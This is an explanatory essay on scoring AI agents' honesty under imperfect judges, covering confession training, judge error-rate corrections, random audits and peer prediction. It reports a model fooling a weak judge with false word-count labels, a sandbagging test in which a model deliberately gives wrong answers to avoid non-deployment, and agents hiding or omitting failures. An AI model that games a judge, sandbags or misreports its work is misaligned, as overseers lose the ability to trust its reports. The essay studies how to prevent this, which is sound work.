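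Honesty earns the most reward on average when the acceptance probability r is higher for a true confession than for a false denial. If the judge wrongly rejects a fraction b of true confessions and wrongly accepts a fraction a of false denials, the condition is 1 − b > a, or a + b < 1. This has the same form as the earlier condition for a verdict to carry information in the right direction, but here the error rates are for confessions and denials. A judge that is bad at finding flaws may still be good at confirming one that somebody has pointed out. Barak and colleagues rely on this difference, since checking a single admitted fault takes less work than searching an answer for every possible fault.

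#### The word-count experiment

They tested the argument by using a deliberately weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks specified how many words each sentence should have, and the judge was bad at counting. In one example, the model had to write a letter from a famous chef, alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words. It learned to write the required number after each sentence. The letter's opening sentence has 11 words but is followed by "(12)".

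Such labels fooled the judge, which became worse at detecting wrong word counts as training went on. But the confessions became more accurate under the same judge, and by the end the model admitted the failure in nearly 100% of cases where its answer had the wrong word counts. In the chef example, the model confessed that the letter didn't meet the word-count requirement and mentioned the misleading labels.

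This is good evidence that a weak judge can reward honest reports about answers it can't grade. But it doesn't show whether the model learned to be honest or to predict the judge, because both policies would lead it to confess if this judge accepts true confessions more often than false denials. To separate them, researchers would have to test the model on failures where they knew the judge preferred a false denial.

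It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the confession reward and how much from the model getting better at recognizing a trick it now used often. Barak and colleagues don't report a run with the same word-count training but no reward for confessions, which would help separate the two.

#### Other tests, and one that got worse

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training, on tests unlike the training tasks. A separate judge model was told which bad behavior each test targeted and checked whether the confession admitted to it. When the tested model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to state that the behavior broke a requirement. Before training, it had often said it was unsure. When it hadn't behaved badly, its confessions were mostly right even before training.

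More complete confessions are useful but not necessarily more honest, since a model that had never tried to hide anything could also start producing them by checking its work more thoroughly. Barak and colleagues found that confessions were more likely to falsely claim compliance when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose. A confused model's credence p is wrong, and rewarding honesty can't make it report a mistake it hasn't noticed.

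Results got worse on one test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. In this test, the model learns that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50%, and it may then give wrong answers on purpose. After the training, fewer confessions fully admitted to this. In most of the new failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. A judge could check what the model did in them but would find it hard to check why.

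Researchers disagree about how well models can report on themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave in situations described in general terms. Their direct answers had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04), and they understated their harmful behavior. Their answers about AI assistants in general predicted their own behavior somewhat better (0.16). Confessing is easier because the model has the full record of what it did and can use the internal calculations that produced the answer. Barak and colleagues expect this access to help but hadn't yet measured how much. *Split Personality Training* (2026) objects that confession training changes the parameters the model uses for its normal work and might make that work worse, so it proposes keeping the honest reporter separate. A separate reporter still has to learn honesty from somebody's verdicts,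 so the condition on r also applies to it.

### When a true confession loses

The condition compares two acceptance probabilities, so even a very convincing confession can be accepted less often than a denial. Suppose an agent has tampered with a record so skillfully that the judge would notice only 2% of the time. A denial then has a 98% chance of acceptance. If the tampering is complicated to explain and the judge fails to follow the explanation 10% of the time, a true confession has only a 90% chance, and the agent does better by denying. Barak and colleagues expect serious, intentional misbehavior to be the easiest kind to prove. That is right for a misplaced "(12)", but a confession has to be more convincing when the agent has hidden its misbehavior better.

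The table gives invented but plausible figures for several reports the refund agent might have to make.

| True report | Judge accepts it | Judge accepts the false alternative | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I skipped the identity check", and the log shows it | 0.95 | 0.40 | truth |
| "I could have searched harder for the missing payment" | 0.60 | 0.85 | falsehood |
| "I refused because I wanted to avoid a review" | 0.50 | 0.80 | falsehood |
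| "The refund failed", because of an error the judge can't see | 0.30 | 0.80 | falsehood |

A skipped check leaves evidence that the agent can point to. Low effort on a vague task leaves little evidence, because the judge doesn't know how good the result could have been. Motives also leave little, as the sandbagging results suggest. A report that a refund failed is a claim about the world rather than the agent's conduct. If the judge's copy of the record lacks the error message, the true report looks unfounded and the false one looks normal. The undetectable fake diamond is an extreme version of this case. The same problem arises even when the judge has all the evidence but holds a mistaken belief, because the true report contradicts that belief.

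An agent can also mislead without saying anything false. For example, it might admit that its message to the customer was too long but leave out the failed refund. A judge who doesn't know that the refund failed may accept this confession as complete. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions may miss "unknown unknowns", because a model might answer honestly about the requirements it lists but never mention a problem that nobody asked about. They consider a model's written reasoning better suited to revealing such problems.

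A judge who trusts confessions too much causes the opposite error. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of true confessions, 80% of false confessions, 85% of true denials and 50% of false denials. If the agent did break a rule, confessing raises its chance of acceptance by 45 percentage points. If it didn't, confessing lowers that chance by only 5 points. To maximize its chance of acceptance, the agent should confess whenever it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it broke the rule. Most confessions made near that threshold would be false.

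Some models already admit to faults readily. *AuditBench* is a set of tests built around models with known hidden traits. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four of these traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, though nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models admitted to the same traits on at most 2.5% of the questions. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since a model can invent citations without special training, but a judge that rewarded any admission could not tell which ones were accurate.

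## Can the score be corrected so that the truth pays best?

A developer can restore the incentive to tell the truth by measuring how often the judge errs and adjusting the score, or by checking a random sample of reports against the truth. A developer who can do neither can compare several reporters' answers, but this works only if the reporters don't make the same mistakes.

### Adjusting for known error rates

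Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, show how to adjust any strictly proper scoring rule for a judge whose error rates are known. Let S(q, 1) be the payment for a report q when the claim is true, and S(q, 0) the payment when it is false. The adjusted rule pays

- after acceptance: [(1 − a)S(q, 1) − bS(q, 0)] / (1 − a − b)
- after rejection: [(1 − b)S(q, 0) − aS(q, 1)] / (1 − a − b).

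If the claim is true, the judge accepts it with probability 1 − b and rejects it with probability b. In the average corrected score, the coefficients of S(q, 0) are −b(1 − b) and +b(1 − b), which cancel. The coefficients of S(q, 1) add up to (1 − a)(1 − b) − ab, which equals 1 − a − b, so dividing by 1 − a − b leaves S(q, 1). If the claim is false, the same steps leave S(q, 0). The agent therefore expects the same score as if its report were scored against the truth, and its best report is p.

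The table applies this to the refund judge with a = 0.40 and b = 0.05, using the Brier payment and a credence of 0.30.

| Report | Paid after acceptance | Paid after rejection | Expected, adjusted | Expected, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (credence) | 0.47 | 1.20 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 0.565 (acceptance probability) | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The payment of 1.20 is more than a perfect forecast earns under the ordinary rule because this judge seldom rejects a true claim, so a rejection is strong evidence and counts for more. In effect, the adjustment replaces the verdict J with (J − a)/(1 − a − b), which is 1.09 after acceptance and −0.73 after rejection. Neither number is a possible outcome, but their probability-weighted average is 0.30, the agent's credence.

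The adjustment makes scores noisier, with a variance that Liu and colleagues show grows with 1/(1 − a − b)². For an honest report of 0.30, the variance is 3.9 times what it would be if the report were scored against the truth. With the typical judge of code feedback (a = 0.75, b = 0.04), it is 16 times as large, so a trainer would need about 16 times as many scored reports to get an equally precise average.

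The proof also assumes that, once we know whether the claim is true, the judge's errors are unrelated to anything else the agent knows.

### The same adjustment in reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) apply the adjustment to rewards for right answers. Both replace a reward of 1 or 0 with (J − a)/(1 − a − b).

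The usual training method can cancel this replacement, because it rescales the rewards within each group of answers. If the judge accepts 4 of 16 answers, the accepted ones get a weight of +1.7 and the others −0.6, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.09 and −0.73. Both works therefore apply the correction after the rescaling. Rescaling wouldn't cancel an adjusted score for stated probabilities in the same way, because the size of the adjustment depends on each answer's reported probability q.

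The first work also proposes a "forward" correction that needs only the false-rejection rate b. It gives each accepted answer a weight of b and each rejected answer a weight of b − 1. If b is 0.2, a right answer is accepted 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The average weight of a wrong answer is negative, so training makes wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for right ones.

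To estimate b during training, the researchers had a small language model recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, and the small model rechecks 60 of the 600 rejected ones and finds 10 of them right. Scaling up gives 100 wrongly rejected answers out of 500 right ones, so b is 0.2. (This counts every acceptance by the checker as correct and trusts the small model's opinion.)

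With this estimate, four models scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher on average across six sets of mathematics problems than with the checker alone. Accepting the answers that the small model approved on recheck, without the correction, led to lower scores than the checker alone for three of the four models.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from data and applied the correction. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. They also prove that, in a simplified version of the training, uncorrected errors lower the accuracy at which the model settles, so longer training wouldn't make up the loss. Gupta and Joshi point out that these experiments left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. In a short test, restoring clipping improved training with uncorrected errors by about 6 points, so some of the damage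 attributed to the errors may have come from leaving it out.

### Measuring the judge's error rates

To estimate a and b, a developer needs claims that people have labeled as true or false. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimate the share of a model's answers that is right by using the share the judge accepts as r in the formula that recovers p, (r − a)/(1 − a − b). They also work out how uncertain that estimate is.

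Suppose a check of 100 false refund claims and 100 true ones finds that the judge accepted 40 of the false claims and rejected 5 of the true ones. The 95% intervals are then roughly 0.30 to 0.50 for a and 0.01 to 0.09 for b. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives an adjusted probability of 0.30 a margin of about 0.12 on either side, so the agent's best report could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.42. More training won't average this error out, because every score uses the same mistaken rates.

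Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 1,240 labels if half of the claims were false, or about 850 if five in six were false. False claims matter more here because a is harder to estimate precisely than b and has more effect at a low credence. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot sample, such as ten claims of each type, to decide how to divide the remaining labels. Their example needs only about 200 labels for an interval shorter than 0.1, partly because its estimated share of right answers is zero and they cut off the part of the interval below zero.

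False claims can also be hard to find. In the study of code feedback, only 7.5% of the comments were invalid. At that rate, a developer who picked comments at random would have to label more than 9,000 to find 700 invalid ones.

### When average error rates mislead

Suppose the company measures error rates of a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 across all its refunds. In the earlier example of a card refund, where a is 0.5 and b is 0, a credence of 0.3 gave an acceptance probability of 0.65. Adjusting the score with the average rates changes the agent's best report to

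(0.65 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2 − 0.1) = 0.643,

so nearly all of the exaggeration remains.

The adjustment can also move an agent's best report further from its credence. For bank transfers, where a is 0.05 and b is 0.35, an agent with a credence of 0.7 has an acceptance probability of 0.47, which is its best report without the adjustment. Adjusting with the average rates lowers its best report to 0.39.

Using the right rates for each kind of refund would restore 0.3 and 0.7 exactly. But each kind would need its own labeled sample, and developers would have to know which kinds to separate. Yue and Vance's judges were especially doubtful about the capitals of former states, a category that few developers would think to sample. Gupta and Joshi describe a reference-free judge that rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

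Average error rates did work in one experiment by the researchers behind the forward correction, even though the checker's errors varied by answer format. The checker rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of all wrong answers. Without a correction, the model's average score fell from 20.3 to 17.6. It rose to 31.2 with the correction that uses both rates, and to 31.9 with the forward correction. However, this model only had to find right answers, so an approximate correction could be enough. A stated probability has to be accurate, and any remaining error in the correction shifts it. Even for finding answers, Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the forward correction failed despite using the true error rate, because the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes.

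A judge's error rates also change as a model learns what the judge accepts. In Zhou's self-play experiment, a rose from 0.651 to 0.906 while b stayed near 0.04. If a developer kept using the rates measured before training, a model with a credence of 0.2 in a claim would eventually score best by reporting 0.85. Lee and colleagues' estimate remains unbiased if the share of right answers changes, but not if the judge starts accepting a larger share of wrong answers, so the developer would have to keep labeling new answers throughout training.

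### Checking a random sample against the truth

Suppose an employee can look up in the bank's ledger whether a refund went through. After the agent has reported, the company picks a random share e of the reports for her to check. In the simplest arrangement, the ledger settles the score for those reports and the judge settles the rest. The agent doesn't know which reports she will check, so its best report is

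ep + (1 − e)r.

With e = 0.05, p = 0.3 and r = 0.565, the agent's best report is 0.552, almost the same as with no checks. Even if she checked half of the reports, the agent would do best to report 0.43. She would have to check 81% of the reports to bring the best report within 0.05 of the agent's credence.

Egashira and colleagues, whose experiment Gupta and Joshi summarize, also found that occasional checks are weak. They alternated a flawed checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every tenth step was enough when the flaw had only stopped progress early. When the flaw had made accuracy collapse, they needed the perfect checker every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that the flawed checker rewarded.

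#### Giving each check more weight

The company can do much better by using each check to correct for the reports that nobody checks. Every report first earns its judged score, S(q, J). If the employee checks the report, the company adds

[S(q, T) − S(q, J)]/e.

A check happens with probability e, so on average this adds S(q, T) − S(q, J). Adding the judged score, S(q, J), cancels the judge's verdict and leaves S(q, T), so the agent's best report is p.

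The company doesn't need to know the judge's error rates, which can differ between questions and change during training. The correction works even if the agent's confidence or explanation sways the judge, because the checks remove, on average, whatever a persuasive report gains in the judged score. It also works for the choice of answer, because J + (T − J)/e averages T.

The table shows the scores when the judge has accepted a false claim and e is 0.05. The last column gives the average score over all outcomes for an agent with a credence of 0.30.

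| Report | No check | Check | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (credence) | 0.51 | 8.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.565 (acceptance probability) | 0.81 | −1.79 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −19.00 | 0.30 |

Statisticians use the same idea in prediction-powered inference, which estimates an average from many machine-made labels and a few true ones. Lee and colleagues warn that the estimate can be biased if the true labels come from a different mix of cases than the rest. The company faces the same problem if it checks mostly simple refunds.

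#### The cost in variance

Large, rare corrections make the score very noisy. For an honest report of 0.30, checking 5% of reports gives 28 times the variance of checking them all. The company would have to check about a third of its refunds to match the variance of the adjustment for known error rates.

A more accurate judge reduces the extra variance, which is proportional to how often the judge is wrong. For claims like this one, the judge is wrong 29.5% of the time, and the variance is 28 times as high as with full checking. If the judge were wrong only 5% of the time, the variance would be 5.5 times as high. With the corrected score, the judge's accuracy affects how quickly the model can learn, but not which report earns the most.

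The training method can undo this correction too. When a trainer divides rewards by the standard deviation of a group of 16, no reward can be more than √15, or about 3.9, standard deviations from the group's average. A reward of −19 shrinks to fit this limit, but checks remain just as rare, so the judge's errors influence the model again. El Mansouri and colleagues also analyze Dr. GRPO, a variant that avoids this problem by subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation.

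#### Checks the agent can predict

The correction fails if the agent can tell which reports the employee will check, because its best report is then dishonest either way. If it knows she won't check, its best report is 0.565, the judge's acceptance probability. If it knows she will, its best report is 0, because the correction for that one report is large enough to cover the 19 others.

The error is smaller when checks are only partly predictable. Suppose the company divides each correction by 0.05, but the employee dislikes messy bank records and checks only 2.5% of the refunds that have them. The best report for a messy refund is then halfway between the credence and the acceptance probability, or 0.43 in the example. The company can check some kinds of refund more often than others, as long as it divides each correction by the actual chance that it checks that kind.

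#### Claims nobody can check

The employee must also be able to find the truth for every kind of claim the agent makes. If no record shows whether a certain kind of refund arrived, the actual chance of checking a claim about it is zero, and the agent scores best by predicting the judge's verdict. The company could leave those refunds out of training, but then the score wouldn't teach the model how to report them.

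The person who checks can also be wrong. If the ledger contains errors, the agent scores best by predicting the ledger, errors included, though the ledger may still be much closer to the truth than the judge's verdict.

### Scoring reporters against one another

Peer prediction rewards each reporter according to what another reporter says. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original method in 2005, and Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) describe it in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*.

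Suppose two inspectors separately examine a refund and say "paid" or "not paid". An inspector who sees signs of payment thinks there is an 80% chance that her colleague will see them too. If she sees no such signs, she puts the chance at 30%. The company knows both numbers and uses her answer to forecast the chance that her colleague will say "paid". It enters 0.8 if she says "paid" and 0.3 if she says "not paid", then pays her for the forecast by the Brier rule. The table gives her expected payment if her colleague is honest.

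| What she saw | Says "paid" | Says "not paid" |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of payment | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| No signs of payment | 0.54 | 0.79 |

The honest report scores highest in both rows, even though nobody finds out whether the money arrived. The method works because the inspector's own observation changes what she expects her colleague to say. It assumes that the two inspectors and the company agree on the probabilities.

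However, two honest inspectors earn only 0.82 each on average, while two who always say "paid" earn 0.96 each, and neither of those two can gain if she alone changes her answer. Kong and colleagues show that, when there are two possible observations and the inspectors' positions are alike, a carefully chosen scoring rule and a small change to the method can make honesty earn more than any other stable arrangement.

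Experiments with people have been discouraging. Kong and colleagues describe one that Gao and others ran on Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Participants were more truthful when they received a flat fee than when they received peer-prediction payments. However, the task took little effort, and the researchers explained only the payments, without telling participants that honesty could be a good strategy.

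#### Estimating error rates from agreement

Liu and colleagues combine peer prediction with their adjusted score. They use a randomly chosen peer's answer as the verdict and estimate its error rates from how often peers agree.

Suppose 70% of claims are true, and each peer accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One peer accepts 69% of all claims, two peers both accept 57.9%, and three peers all accept 51.27%. Liu and colleagues prove that these three percentages determine the error rates, apart from one ambiguity. The same percentages would arise if 30% of claims were true and the peers accepted 20% of true claims and 90% of false ones. The developer therefore has to know whether more than half of the claims are true.

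They tested the method on 14 sets of human forecasts and answers, comparing each person's score based on peers' answers with their score based on the real outcomes. The correlation between the two was above 0.8 in 9 of the 14 sets for each of the Brier, logarithmic and rank-based rules. The penalties based on peers' answers were about 20% too low. When the researchers kept only four or five forecasts per question, the correlations fell, and the simpler proxy score by Witkowski and colleagues more often reached the highest levels under the Brier and logarithmic rules. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between five such scores in how well they picked good forecasters.

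The method depends on peers making mistakes independently. Liu and Chen compared estimated and true error rates in seven of these datasets. In one, where people judged images of skin lesions, the true rates were a = 0.43 and b = 0.29, but the estimates were only 0.29 and 0.13, probably because people often misjudged the same images and the method counted their agreement as accuracy. With those estimates, the best report under the adjusted score for a credence of 0.9 would be 0.68, the same as with no adjustment.

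#### When agreeing on a mistake pays

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give the example of asking people which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert who expects the others to say Florida earns more by saying Florida too.

Scoring people on agreement can also reward laziness. In another of their examples, students grade essays that are either good or bad. Students who read for quality reach the right judgment 70% of the time, so two of them agree on 58% of essays. Two students who judge only by length always agree, even though length is unrelated to quality in the example. A method that rewards agreement would therefore give higher scores to the students who judge by length than to those who read for quality.

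Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking experts for their own answers and for what less informed people would say. The method pays more for information that is harder to get, and it assumes experts can predict common mistakes. The organizer has to know in advance which information is more valuable or learn this from many tasks.

Language models from the same family are likely to share mistakes. Suppose several models examine the refund record, and only one detects the error message. Its probability that the refund went through falls to 0.3, but it assigns probability 0.95 to a peer reporting "paid". With average error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the best report under the adjusted score would be (0.95 − 0.2)/0.7. This is above 1, so the model would score best by reporting certainty that the refund went through.

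Most experiments that reward language models for agreeing with one another, or with themselves, have used simpler methods than peer prediction. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers rewarded three models for matching the majority of their own answers. Average accuracy stayed flat or rose, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%.

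A little outside checking helped. In a second study, a formal proof checker tested the majority answer before the model received its reward. Training this way gave an average score of 35.40, compared with 35.56 for training with correct answers. In a third, labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

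Researchers have also tried to account for shared mistakes when combining several judges' verdicts. One method beat majority voting on most tests, but in another study such methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. Neither study used the combined verdict as a training reward.

### When nobody can find out the truth

Some questions can't be checked at all. Suppose a refund may have gone to a thief who took over the customer's account, and no record would show whether it did. The agent has noticed something odd about the account and gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that the real customer got the money. The judge hasn't noticed anything odd and will accept that claim with probability 0.8.

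No formula based only on verdicts can fix this. A second refund could look the same to the judge and to every other reporter, while the agent's private evidence leads it to a credence of 0.9. Each possible report would have the same expected score in both cases, because everything that determines the score is the same. The best report would therefore also be the same, so it can't be honest in both. Liu and colleagues similarly note that no method can guarantee truthful reports without access to the truth if reporters can coordinate on other information they share.

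A developer could measure the judge's error rates on refunds that people can check and use them to correct the score on refunds that people can't check. With a = 0.40 and b = 0.05, the best report would fall from 0.8 to 0.73. The correction helps only to the extent that the judge makes the same mistakes on both kinds of refund, which nobody can test.

Random checks don't directly help with claims that nobody can check. They could help indirectly if the agent learns one way of reporting from the refunds that people check and uses it for all refunds, but the score doesn't reward it for doing so. If the truth comes out later, for instance because the customer complains, the company can wait and use that as a check. But customers who never notice the theft won't complain, so the sample would miss those cases.

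If the judge commits to an answer before seeing the agent's explanation, the explanation can't influence that answer, but the judge would still answer that the refund arrived. Peer prediction could help if some of the other reporters, such as a fraud investigator who had seen the same thief before, had independent evidence of the theft. More copies of a model that reads only the refund record wouldn't provide that evidence.
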